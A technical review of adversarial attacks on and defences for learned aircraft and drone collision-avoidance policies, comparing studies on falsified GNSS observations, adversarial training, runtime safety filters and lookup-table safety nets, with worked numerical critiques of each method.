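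As designed, this search would probably miss the hijacking. It favors likely events because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a collision is nearly always possible if another vehicle behaves badly enough. An aircraft that shadows another for minutes and cuts across its path is very unlikely under a model of normal traffic, but a hostile pilot would do it on purpose. The search also looks only for an NMAC, and an attacker can divert an aircraft without causing one. Bertoin and colleagues recommend adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning for future certification. To find attacks like theirs, testers would have to add a hostile pilot to the traffic model and count a diversion as a failure.

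### Later work on hostile intruders

Much of the later research on attacks by physical movement concerns drone swarms. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022) describes a tool that sends attack drones to disrupt a simulated swarm and uses the swarm's reactions to choose the next test. The tool found 42 logic flaws in four swarm algorithms, and the developers acknowledged all of them. *RSFuzz* (2024) also uses attack drones that interfere without touching the swarm, and guides its search by measuring how well the swarm follows its behavioural constraints. By contrast, *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* covers attacks that herd robots with false data.

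*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a simplified ACAS X example in which the intruder may or may not follow the avoidance rules. The ownship uses radio calls and the intruder's flight path to judge whether the intruder is following them. This could help against an uncooperative aircraft, but the simulated intruder keeps one acceleration for the whole encounter, so it cannot respond to the ownship's turns as the hijacker does.

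Bertoin and colleagues suggested a different defence, in which the attacker and the target train against each other so that the target learns an avoidance policy that resists manipulation. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained two drones this way, one carrying a net and the other trying to escape it. Their target learns to evade capture, whereas a delivery drone would have to keep its distance from the attacker and still reach its destination.

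## Training drone policies on falsified observations

A policy trained only on accurate readings responds to a false one as if it were true. Adversarial training feeds the policy falsified observations in simulation, so it learns to act safely on them. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to keeping small delivery drones apart while an adversary falsifies the position of every aircraft in view.

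### Drones that can only change speed

The experiment ran in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. Two routes, each about 10 km long, cross at one waypoint and merge at a later one. The drones resemble Amazon's MK30. They cruise at 20 metres per second and can fly at speeds from 7.5 to 36 metres per second. They enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds, so at cruising speed each starts at least 600 metres behind the one before it.

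A drone cannot leave its route, so its policy controls only its speed. At each one-second step, the policy slows the drone down by 2.57 metres per second (5 knots), holds its speed or speeds it up by the same amount. All the drones run the same policy, but each has its own observation, which covers itself and up to five others within 500 metres. For each aircraft, the observation contains two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the last speed command. Each drone gets its own position from satellite navigation, and its neighbours broadcast theirs, also from satellite navigation, through Remote ID. Corrupted navigation signals can therefore falsify the whole observation at once.

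The reward depends on the true positions. An intruder more than 500 metres away incurs no penalty. Within 500 metres, the penalty grows to 0.08 as the distance shrinks to 100 metres, then jumps to 1.08 because Zongo and colleagues count any pass within 100 metres as an NMAC. Changing speed also carries a small penalty.

At each step, a false observation replaces the true one with probability R. In a false observation, each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 60 metres, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees. The 60-metre limit comes from satellite navigation errors measured among tall buildings.

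### How the adversary chooses a false picture

Let S be the true picture, Ξ the false one and κ the list of bounds. The value V(S) is the expected total reward from S under the policy, with later rewards discounted. The adversary looks for the allowed picture with the lowest value:

minimise V(Ξ), subject to |Ξᵢ − Sᵢ| ≤ κᵢ for every input i

An exact search is slow when V is a neural network, so Zongo and colleagues replace V with a linear approximation around S. Writing δ for Ξ − S, this gives

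V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + Σᵢ (∂V/∂Sᵢ) δᵢ

Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the adversary can minimise the terms separately. If the derivative is positive, the lowest choice is δᵢ = −κᵢ. If it is negative, the lowest choice is δᵢ = +κᵢ. Combining these choices gives the false picture in a single formula, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V rises by 0.002 for each metre added to an intruder's x coordinate, and falls by 0.001 for each metre added to its y coordinate and by 0.03 for each metre per second added to its speed. The adversary then reports an x coordinate 60 metres too low, a y coordinate 60 metres too high and a speed 2 metres per second too high. The approximation predicts that V falls by 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.24.

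The formula adapts the fast gradient sign method by replacing the loss with the value and giving each input its own physical bound. It still requires only one gradient per picture.

Zongo and colleagues prove that the error of the approximation is at most ½L‖κ‖², where L limits how quickly the gradient of V can change. This error is tiny for small bounds. But they note that no finite L exists where two linear pieces of a network meet, and that the error there depends on how much the gradient changes within the box of allowed observations. They do not measure that change, which could be large because 60 metres is a big step compared with the 100-metre distance at which the penalty jumps.

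### Two penalties that keep decisions stable

Zongo and colleagues first train a policy on true observations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common DRL method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They then freeze this "teacher" and the network that estimates its values. Next, they train a new policy while falsifying observations at rates of 0, 5, 15, 25, 35 and 50%. They always use the teacher's value network to generate the false observations.

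The second phase adds two penalties, both of which use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one set of probabilities q departs from another set p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

Suppose the policy, given the true observation, assigns a probability of 0.8 to slowing, 0.1 to holding and 0.1 to speeding up. A false observation that changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.04, and one that changes them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.86.

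The invariance penalty is the average divergence between the policy's choices on the true picture and on the false one:

D(π(· | S) ‖ π(· | Ξ))

The anchoring penalty compares the new policy with the teacher, using only true pictures:

D(π_teacher(· | S) ‖ π(· | S))

Each penalty has a weight of 0.01. The first makes the policy's decisions less sensitive to falsification, and the second keeps them close to decisions that already worked.

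To test the penalties, Zongo and colleagues removed each in turn. With the invariance penalty alone, training became unstable and the drones had many NMACs even at R = 0. They conclude that requiring consistent outputs without a stable reference ruins what the network has learned. A useless policy that always gives the same command would satisfy this penalty perfectly. With anchoring alone, the policy stayed safe at low falsification rates but deteriorated sharply above about 50%, so the invariance penalty seems to matter most when most observations are falsified. They do not report results with neither penalty, which would have shown how much training on falsified observations achieves by itself.

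A small average invariance penalty B also limits the expected loss in value. The limit is

γR/(1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B)

where Q_max is the largest possible size of a Q-value and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. At R = 0.35 this comes to about 35 · Q_max · √(2B). Two values can never differ by more than 2Q_max in any case, so the limit is informative only if B is below about 0.0017. That is over twenty times smaller than the mild change in the example above. The researchers do not report the B that their policy reached, so the formula does not yet guarantee anything about these drones.

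### Near misses with and without the training

Zongo and colleagues tested both policies at falsification rates (R) from 0 to 1, averaging the results over 100 episodes. Without falsification, the two were about equally safe. The ordinary policy kept NMACs near zero up to R ≈ 0.25, but then they rose steeply, to about 18 per episode at R = 0.95. The robust policy kept them near zero up to R ≈ 0.35 and had about 5 per episode at R = 0.95. It also kept a larger minimum distance between drones, and the difference grew with R.

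Adversarial training therefore prevented about 70% of the NMACs at the highest falsification rate quoted, a rate well above the 50% maximum used in training. It had a much smaller effect on the highest rate at which the policy stayed nearly safe, which rose from about one falsified observation in four to one in three. The study does not state how many flights an episode contains, so these counts cannot be converted into a risk per flight.

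The ordinary policy probably tolerates 25% falsification because each step is falsified independently, so long runs of false pictures are rare. One wrong speed command moves a drone only 2.57 metres from where it should be if the next command reverses it. Ten wrong commands in a row to speed up would put a drone cruising at 20 metres per second more than 110 metres too far ahead, even with the limit on its top speed. The chance that ten given pictures in a row are all false is about one in a million at R = 0.25, but 60% at R = 0.95. Attacks on the ACAS Xu networks also usually had to continue through most of the encounter.

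Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this independence as their first limitation, and they expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. A real spoofer can shift a receiver's reported position gradually, so that the errors persist in one direction. An attacker who falsified only 10% of a flight, but continuously around the crossing, might cause more NMACs than one who falsified 35% of it at random moments.

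The second limit is that the experiment compared the robust policy only with an ordinary one. It therefore shows that this training helps, but not that the formula is better than a slower search for falsified observations or than plain random errors of up to 60 metres. Random errors would be the more informative comparison, because they take almost no computation to generate. The simulation also leaves out delayed and missing broadcasts.

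### Why the lowest-valued picture may not be the most dangerous

The adversary selects the picture that would be worst if it were true. The general formulation by Zhang and colleagues instead counts the harm that the resulting command does in the true situation:

Zongo and colleagues: minimise V(Ξ)

Zhang and colleagues: minimise Σₐ π(a | Ξ) Q(S, a)

The two adversaries can falsify the same observation in opposite ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another drone is 150 metres away on a converging route and that slowing down would avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

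| False picture | Its value if it were true | Command it produces | True value of that command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder much closer | −1.1 | Slow down | −0.1 |
| Intruder much farther away | 0 | Hold speed | −1.0 |

The adversary in the experiment chooses a falsified observation that raises a false alarm but happens to produce the right command, while the adversary of Zhang and colleagues chooses one that hides the danger and leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

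False alarms can also cause NMACs, because a drone that brakes for an imaginary conflict may let the drone behind it come too close, or may reach the crossing at the same time as another. The attack does serious damage, since the ordinary policy has 18 NMACs per episode under it. But an adversary that hid real conflicts might do more, and the robust policy probably saw few such observations in training, so its 5 NMACs per episode cannot be taken as a worst case. The proof about the formula's accuracy does not change this, because it concerns how closely the formula approaches the lowest V(Ξ), not the most harmful command.

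### How far two errors of 60 metres can shift an intruder

The 60-metre bound applies to each aircraft separately. If the adversary shifts the ownship's observed position 60 metres one way along an axis and the intruder's 60 metres the other way, their apparent separation along that axis changes by 120 metres. If it does this on both axes, the total change is about 170 metres. Both changes exceed the 100 metres that define an NMAC.

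The formula tends to produce this combination. If the value depends mainly on the distance between two aircraft, moving the intruder east has the same effect as moving the ownship west. The two derivatives then have opposite signs, and the adversary shifts the aircraft's apparent positions in opposite directions by the full amount. Two drones 220 metres apart along one axis can appear to be 100 metres apart. To hide a conflict, an adversary could make a pair 100 metres apart appear to be 220 metres apart.

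With errors this large, no policy can determine from one false observation whether an NMAC is about to happen. It can keep wider margins, which would probably slow traffic, or rely on accurate observations at other times. Comparing successive observations would help, because a drone that flies at most 36 metres per second cannot move 60 metres in a second. But the only past information in the policy's input is the last speed command, so it could not learn to make that comparison in training.

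The method also falsifies the observations separately for each ownship, so one drone may receive a neighbour's position with an error to the east while another receives it with an error to the west. A single false broadcast would give both the same error, and interference that shifted all the drones' apparent positions by the same amount in the same direction would leave their apparent separations unchanged. In this respect the adversary in the experiment is harsher than a shared source of error, even though its falsifications never persist.

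### Training on gradually stronger attacks

Two studies from June 2025 took other approaches to the same problem, in a simpler simulation. In *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained one policy on attacks of increasing strength. They call a policy "antifragile" if it adapts under attack instead of merely withstanding it.

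A single drone flies in three dimensions to a fixed goal about 13 units away, avoiding moving obstacles that represent other aircraft and do not react to it. The policy receives nine numbers: the relative positions of the goal and the nearest obstacle, and that obstacle's velocity. It steers the drone by setting three parameters of a path planner, which models the route as water flowing towards the goal and around obstacles. A conflict occurs when the drone comes within 1.9 units of an obstacle, which is a protective radius of 1.5 plus a buffer of 0.4.

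Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a DRL method for actions that can take any value in a range.
2. Train "action-robust" policies, for which a learned adversary contributes a share α of every action. Among shares of 0.1 to 0.4, Panda and colleagues chose 0.1.
3. Generate false observations from the gradient of the ordinary policy's loss.
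4. Adapt the action-robust policy to these observations in stages, raising the bound ε by 0.25 each time, up to 4.0.

The fourth step aims to keep the policy's value estimates stable. It uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between an estimate and the reward plus the next estimate:

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

At each stage, training keeps the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. The Wasserstein-1 distance measures the gap as the average distance values in one distribution must move to match the other. For example, the distance between errors of 0, 1 and 2 and errors of 1, 2 and 3 is 1.

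Panda and colleagues tested the final policy with eight obstacles. One attack used 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The other imitated spoofing by adding a constant bias of 0.05 units to the drone's position at every step. The rewards were as follows, with higher (less negative) numbers better:

| Policy | Gradient attack, ε = 4.0 | Gradient attack, ε = 5.0 | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DDPG) | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
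| Action-robust, noisy actions | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |
| Action-robust, occasional takeover | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Trained on gradually stronger attacks | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |

The new policy did best in every column. Its lead over the ordinary policy was about 16% under spoofing but only 5 to 7% under the gradient attacks, which is about a third of the standard deviation between runs. Panda and colleagues also report over 30% fewer conflicts than with the ordinary policy, the only other policy in that comparison.

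Surprisingly, the ordinary policy earned higher rewards than all four rival robust methods under every attack. Either robust training usually makes this drone perform worse, or the researchers did not tune the rival methods well for this task. A higher reward does not necessarily mean a safer policy, because the reward combines safety with path length. Panda and colleagues note that two of the rivals, meta-learning and the method of Zhang and colleagues, reduced conflicts but took inefficient routes.

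Because the observations are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a bound of 4.0 lets the gradient attacks shift each input by up to four standard deviations, far outside what the drone normally encounters. Five of the six policies scored better at a bound of 5.0 than at 4.0. An attacker with the larger bound could reuse the smaller perturbation, so the worst case at 5.0 must be at least as bad as at 4.0. The gradient search evidently missed stronger attacks, unless random variation between runs hid their effect.

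The spoofing attack has the opposite problem, since a bias of only 0.05 units, a thirtieth of the protective radius, drastically cut the rivals' rewards. Panda and colleagues mention an "induced drift", which suggests that the bias accumulated from step to step. If so, it would have reached 5 units after 100 steps.

Their theory does not guarantee the improvement either. One lemma limits the distance between two distributions of states to a constant times the distance between the TD errors they produce. The standard result for smooth functions instead limits the distance between the TD errors to a constant times the distance between the states. Very different sets of states can give identical TD errors, so matching the errors does not ensure that the policy copes with the states.

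In a later version of the study, the researchers varied the training schedule and tested the results against spoofing. Stopping the bound's increase at 3.0, 4.0 or 5.0 gave similar average numbers of conflicts, but 4.0 gave the least variation. Raising the bound in steps of 0.25 earned higher rewards than steps of 1.0 or 2.0, which supports raising it gradually. The researchers left tests with independently trained copies of the policy to future work.

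### Switching between robust policies

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) used the same kind of simulation but kept five policies, the ordinary one and four action-robust ones with α from 0.1 to 0.4. The most stable policy varied with attack strength. It was the one with α = 0.2 at ε = 1.0 and the one with α = 0.3 from ε = 1.5 to 2.5.

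A method called discounted Thompson sampling chooses among them. For each policy it stores a count of successes and a count of failures, which together define a range of plausible success rates. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws one plausible success rate for each policy at random.
2. It uses the policy with the highest draw.
3. It multiplies all the old counts by 0.8 and adds the new result to the counts of the policy it used.

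A policy with few recent trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so it occasionally gets a high draw and another trial. The discount lets the method respond when the attack changes, but it also limits each policy's counts to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 trials. With counts this low, the method must keep trying inferior policies, which conflicts with Panda and Guo's theorem that it eventually settles on the best one. A second theorem, that rewards keep improving under attack, relies on differentiating both sides of an inequality, which is invalid because a quantity can fall while staying above a rising lower limit.

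The probability of a "success" here depends on how little an attack shifts the policy's value estimates from its estimates on true observations, so a success does not mean a safe flight. A simulator can supply both true and false observations, but a drone under attack has only the false ones. Panda and Guo trained the switching method in advance on simulated attacks with ε from 0.5 to 2.5. To keep learning from a real attack, the drone would need another measure of success.

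They tested the method with four moving obstacles, under a 50-step gradient attack and under spoofing with a random bias of 0.04 to 0.06 units. They report average rewards 50% higher under the gradient attack. The number of conflict-free flights was about 5% higher than with adversarial training and about 10% higher than with a method in which an adversary occasionally chooses the drone's action. Under spoofing, switching also earned higher rewards than the other methods and kept the drone closer to its route.

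The 5% gain over adversarial training is hard to attribute to switching itself. The adversarially trained policy was trained on attacks with ε = 1.0, but some tests used ε = 2.0 and 2.5, which the switching method had already encountered. Adversarial training also produced less variation in the number of conflicts. The comparison left out the α = 0.3 policy on its own, which was the most stable choice at ε = 1.5 and above and might have done as well without switching. In the curriculum study, however, α = 0.1 was the most stable share, so the ranking depends on the measure of stability or the range of attacks.

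### The cost in unattacked flight

A robust policy could avoid NMACs by keeping drones so far apart that deliveries take much longer. Zongo and colleagues found no loss of safety at R = 0, but they report no flight times, energy use or traffic throughput. Their reward also does not directly penalize delay or slow flying. The anchoring penalty probably limits delays by keeping the policy close to the teacher, but the teacher's delays are unknown too.

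The effect of the two other methods on unattacked flight is unknown, even for safety. Panda and colleagues give no result for their final policy without an attack. The later version describes the action-robust policy from which the adaptation starts as "optimal under nominal conditions", which suggests that the adapted policy may do worse in those conditions, but it gives no figure for the loss. In both studies, training rewards fall or become more erratic as α increases, but they do not measure this loss because the learned adversary was interfering with the actions during training.

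Switching could in principle avoid this drawback by using the ordinary policy whenever there is no attack. But Panda and Guo trained the switching method only on attacks of 0.5 and above, and they do not report which policy it selects when the observations are accurate. The method would also need a way to detect when an attack has ended.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test than an unfamiliar attack. The spoofing bias in the two 2025 studies was unfamiliar to the policies, but its size did not depend on their behaviour, so it did not exploit their weaknesses.

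Zongo and colleagues kept their adversary fixed so that it would always exploit the same weaknesses while the policy learned. An attacker who obtained the robust policy could compute false observations from that policy's value network. The study does not specify which network produced the false observations in the tests. If it was the teacher's, the attack was designed for the ordinary policy, and some of the gap between 18 and 5 NMACs would reflect how poorly the attack suited the robust policy.

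In the curriculum study, the attacker copies the policy by observing and imitating it, then uses the copy to compute gradients. The false observations in training came from the ordinary policy. Panda and colleagues do not make clear whether the tests used new gradients for each defence, so the tests may not have attacked the defended policies themselves. The better scores at the larger bound suggest that the attack was weak either way.

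Panda and Guo did not test an attack aimed at the switching between policies. An attacker who knew the five policies could look for a perturbation that misleads all of them, for example by averaging their gradients. The attacker could also alternate between weak and strong perturbations every few seconds, too quickly for a switching method with a memory of five trials to adapt.

A stronger test would freeze each defended policy and train a new adversary against it, rewarding the adversary for every near mid-air collision (NMAC) and letting it sustain an error over many steps. In Krish and colleagues' pole-balancing comparison, a trained adversary needed far smaller errors than a timed gradient attack did.

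## Correcting a policy's inputs or overriding its commands in flight

Adversarial training produces a new policy, but an operator who already has a tested one may prefer to leave it unchanged and add a layer that works during the flight. In July 2026, Zongo and Wei compared two such layers in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They used a policy trained only on accurate observations and the same kind of simulated drone traffic as the March 2026 study of adversarial training.

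Both layers first calculate the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the received data. The command filter then checks the policy's speed command against that picture and replaces the command if it fails the check. The input filter instead feeds the picture to the policy and accepts the resulting command.

### The most dangerous picture consistent with the data

The simulated attack shifts the observation at every one-second step:

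o = (1 − R)s + Rξ, where |ξᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ κᵢ

The received observation o lies between the true state s and a false state ξ, and the severity R sets how far it moves towards ξ. The bounds κ are the same as in March, 60 metres for positions and 2 metres per second for speeds. The adversary chooses ξ to hide danger, making drones appear farther apart than they are and separating when they are closing.

Each true value therefore lies within Rκ of the received one. The filters are not given R, so their designer has to assume a maximum severity, R_max. If R_max is 0.7, each coordinate could be wrong by up to 42 metres and each speed by up to 1.4 metres per second.

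To compare the possible pictures, Zongo and Wei use a barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two drones with relative position r and relative velocity v, it is

h = (‖r‖² − 100²) + α r·v

The first term is positive when the drones are more than 100 metres apart, the distance that defines an NMAC here. The second term is negative when they are getting closer. The squared distance changes at a rate of 2r·v, so h is roughly the squared distance α/2 seconds from now minus 100². The main results use α = 5 seconds, which corresponds to about 2.5 seconds ahead.

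Moving the drones towards each other gives the lowest h. In an invented example, an intruder appears to be 250 metres ahead on the same straight route, and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. The correction moves each drone 42 metres towards the other, which leaves a gap of 166 metres. If the speeds stay as reported, h falls from 46,250 to 13,406.

The printed formulas do not always find the worst case, because they shift each coordinate by the full amount even when this carries the drones past each other. If the intruder in the example above were also 10 metres to one side, the formulas would put it 74 metres to the other side, at a distance of 182 metres instead of the worst-case 166.

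### Checking commands against the picture

The command filter requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

with γ = 0.2, so a command may use up at most a fifth of the safety margin in one second. It tests all three speed commands on the corrected picture and chooses the acceptable one closest to the policy's choice. If none is acceptable, it takes the one with the highest next h. In the example, the margin has to stay above 10,725:

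| Command | Gap after one second | h after one second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 163.6 m | 14,768 | allowed |
| Hold speed | 161.0 m | 11,896 | allowed |
| Speed up | 158.4 m | 9,103 | blocked |

A policy given the reported gap of 250 metres might hold its speed, and the command filter would allow this even though the true gap could be 166 metres. The input filter would instead give the policy the 166-metre gap, and the policy might well slow down.

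### Near misses with each filter

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes at each severity, with about 65 drones per episode. The command filter made no statistically detectable difference to NMACs at any assumed severity. The input filter, with R_max = 0.7, cut the average across all severities from 0.24 to 0.02 NMACs per episode and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres.

The table below adds a calculation of the error in apparent separation before and after the correction, for two drones separated along one axis. A positive error makes them appear farther apart than they are.

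| Severity R | Error before correction | Error after correction | NMACs, no filter | NMACs, input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | −84 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | +30 m | −54 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | +42 m | −42 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | +60 m | −24 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | +90 m | +6 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | +120 m | +36 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The filter works largely by subtracting the attack. It does best at middling severities and worst at the lowest, where it corrects far too much, and the highest, where it corrects far too little. Results for other values of R_max fit this account. At 0.1, the correction totals only 12 metres, and NMACs remained high from R = 0.25 upwards. At 1.0, the correction is 120 metres, and the filter caused more NMACs than it prevented when the data were accurate.

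With R_max = 0.7, the NMAC rate on accurate data rises from 0.02 to 0.08, or from 2 to 8 NMACs in 100 episodes. If NMACs occur independently, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the size of the increase is uncertain. At full severity, NMACs fall from 67 to 8, a reduction far too large to be due to chance.

The extra NMACs the filter causes when there is no attack still matter because navigation data are normally accurate. If the figures are accurate, an always-on filter reduces total NMACs only if at least a fifth of episodes are under attack at a typical severity, or about 9% at full severity. A detector that switched the filter on when it found signs of interference could avoid many of the extra NMACs, but the experiment does not include one.

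### Why overriding commands did so little

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers one second, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. Overriding a single command can disrupt such a sequence, while correcting the input lets the policy complete it.

They support this by varying α. With the command filter, the NMAC rate was moderate when α was 1 second, about the same as with no filter when it was 10 seconds, and higher still at 20. The input filter was about equally safe at every value, but the formulas for the corrected picture do not contain α. The policy therefore received the same correction each time, so the result does not show that the input filter is robust.

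For R_max up to 0.7, the command filter changed relatively few commands, so it probably failed mainly by letting through commands based on false data, as in the example above, rather than by breaking sequences. At R_max = 1.0 and low severity, it changed almost every command, yet the drones were about as safe as without it. If broken sequences were the main problem, replacing nearly every command should have done visible harm.

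In barrier function theory, a pair of drones that starts with a positive h and meets the condition at every step should never reach a negative h. Zongo and Wei found that at least one command almost always met the condition, yet NMACs were as frequent as without the filter. The prediction behind the condition may have been wrong too often, because it assumes that the intruder keeps its speed for the next second, while in the simulation every drone can change speed each second.

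Overriding can work better when the policy learns alongside the filter. Filters that consider one pair of aircraft at a time can create conflicting requirements. For example, an aircraft between two others may have to slow down for the one ahead and speed up for the one behind. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) train the policy to avoid such crowded situations, then let a filter adjust its command for the most urgent pair. In tests with small drones and simulated air taxis, this significantly reduced conflicts compared with methods that lacked these layers. However, the method relies on accurate positions.

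### Using the learned values to choose a command

Another approach changes the command but keeps the policy's long-term knowledge. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a layer to a trained network that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on each action's Q-value over all possible true states. The layer then picks the action with the highest limit. In the ideal case, where the limits are exact, the two rules are:

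Zongo and Wei's input filter: a = π(s*), where s* is the possible state with the lowest h

Everett and colleagues: a = the action with the highest value of min over possible s of Q(s, a)

The second rule considers a separate worst case for each action. For a drone between two others, speeding up is most dangerous if the drone ahead is closer than reported, and slowing down is most dangerous if the one behind is closer. The input filter has to combine these cases into a single input. Its formula gives the ownship a different corrected position for each intruder, but the policy accepts only one, and Zongo and Wei do not explain how they choose it.

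Everett and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot avoiding a pedestrian, with an attacker who falsified the pedestrian's position. Collisions fell as the designers increased the assumed error. But the robot's reward dropped once the assumed error passed about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. The best setting was close to the size of the attack, so this method also depends on a good estimate of that size.

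An earlier add-on for aircraft avoids that guess but offers little protection. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, add random noise to the inputs five times and take a majority vote on the speed command. They also randomly switch off parts of the network. In heavy traffic on one unfamiliar route layout, the combination raised the average number of aircraft that crossed without a conflict from 18.8 to 29.2. They did not test it against an attacker. The noisy copies all centre on the received reading, so the vote would do little to correct a large, consistent shift in that reading.

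### What the input filter takes on trust

The filter assumes that headings are correct because drones measure them with magnetic and inertial sensors. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an adversary who could falsify headings might defeat it, for example by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. They suggest an R_max of about 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs, but these values are estimates for expected conditions, and an attacker may not stay within them.

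The filter also assumes that the attacker is hiding danger. Zongo and Wei argue that this assumption also covers errors that are less adversarial. But if an attacker made drones appear closer together, the filter would increase the error. At full severity, the attack would remove 120 metres from the apparent separation and the filter another 84, so two drones 304 metres apart would appear to be 100 metres apart. The experiment did not test such false alarms.

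Even without an attack, the filter makes drones slow down earlier and more often, which can lengthen flights and reduce the traffic a route can carry. Zongo and Wei did not measure either effect. They also leave open whether the filter would add anything to a policy with adversarial training, although they expect the two defences to complement each other.

### Why the March attack caused far more near misses

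Without a filter, the July policy had 0.67 NMACs per episode at R = 1, while the ordinary policy in the March study by Zongo and colleagues had about 18 at R = 0.95. The two studies define R differently. In the March study, R is the probability that false data replace the true data, with a new random draw every second. In the July study, it is the fraction of the full shift applied at every step. At R = 0.5, the March policy receives position errors of up to 60 metres half the time and accurate data otherwise, while the July policy receives errors of up to 30 metres all the time.

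This difference almost disappears near R = 1, where both attacks can shift nearly every picture by the full amount, so it cannot explain a 27-fold gap.

The adversaries' aims are a more likely reason. Under the July attack, two drones 100 metres apart may appear to be 220 metres apart. That is still well within the 500 metres at which the March reward starts to penalise closeness, and the July policy followed the same training framework, so it may still react, but later. The March adversary instead picks the observation that the value network rates lowest, which can produce false alarms. It also follows the sign of a gradient that can flip from one second to the next, so a neighbour's reported coordinate can jump by 120 metres between readings. A policy that reacts to a new imaginary conflict each second could easily create real ones. The March attack also shifts headings by up to 5 degrees.

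The comparison is evidence against the assumption that hiding danger does more harm than raising false alarms. But the July adversary only makes drones look farther apart and does not search for the inputs that lead to the worst command, so there may be more damaging ways to hide danger. The traffic or the trained policies may also differ between the studies. Zongo and Wei describe how the attack models differ but do not reconcile the NMAC figures. Running one policy under both attacks in the same traffic would show how much the attack itself matters.

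### A table of the network's own mistakes

The "safety net" that Christensen and colleagues proposed in August 2026 also leaves a trained network unchanged, but it addresses a different weakness: the errors a network makes when imitating a collision avoidance table. It stores the correct advisory for every grid point where the network errs. In flight, the system checks this store first and uses the network only if the state is not there.

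Safety nets have been built for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems by Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Points the networks get right | Size of networks | Size of store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

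Producing an advisory takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation processor. A safety net for the full ACAS Xu would be much larger, because HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at a single value.

To test whether this helps against false readings, let T be the table's advisory and N the network's. In the true state s, the right advisory is T(s). A false reading o makes the network alone give N(o), and the safety net changes this to T(o). If Q(s, a) is the table's score for advisory a in the true state, with high scores best, the damage has two parts:

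Q(s, T(s)) − Q(s, N(o)) = [Q(s, T(o)) − Q(s, N(o))] + [Q(s, T(s)) − Q(s, T(o))]

The safety net removes the error caused by the network's mistake but not the one caused by the false reading. Suppose an intruder is ahead and to the right, but the reading puts it to the left. The table may then advise a strong right turn, and the safety net reproduces that advisory exactly, turning the ownship towards the intruder.

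Removing the first bracket gives some protection against an attacker limited to tiny errors. Such an attacker could look for true states close to one of the network's mistakes, and the safety net corrects those mistakes at the grid points. The gain is probably small for HCAS, because its networks err at only 0.35% of grid points and an attacker can still target every border between advisories in the table. Christensen and colleagues did not test their system against false readings.

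Rounding live readings could also create new weak points. Readings rarely fall exactly on the grid, so the system rounds each one to the nearest grid point. In HCAS, the grid points for both angles are 9 degrees apart. A false reading has no effect if it rounds to the same grid point as the true one, but halfway between two points a tiny error changes the angle that the system uses by 9 degrees. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues (2021) avoids this reliance on single points by checking the network over continuous boxes of states.

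Training a network to identify only the best advisory, not to reproduce all the scores, also makes it harder to add a defence against false readings. The rule of Everett and colleagues needs meaningful scores to compare the worst cases of different advisories. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks this way because it greatly reduced the number of mistakes to store. Julian and Kochenderfer kept the scores in their networks because systems like ACAS X use them when there are several intruders.

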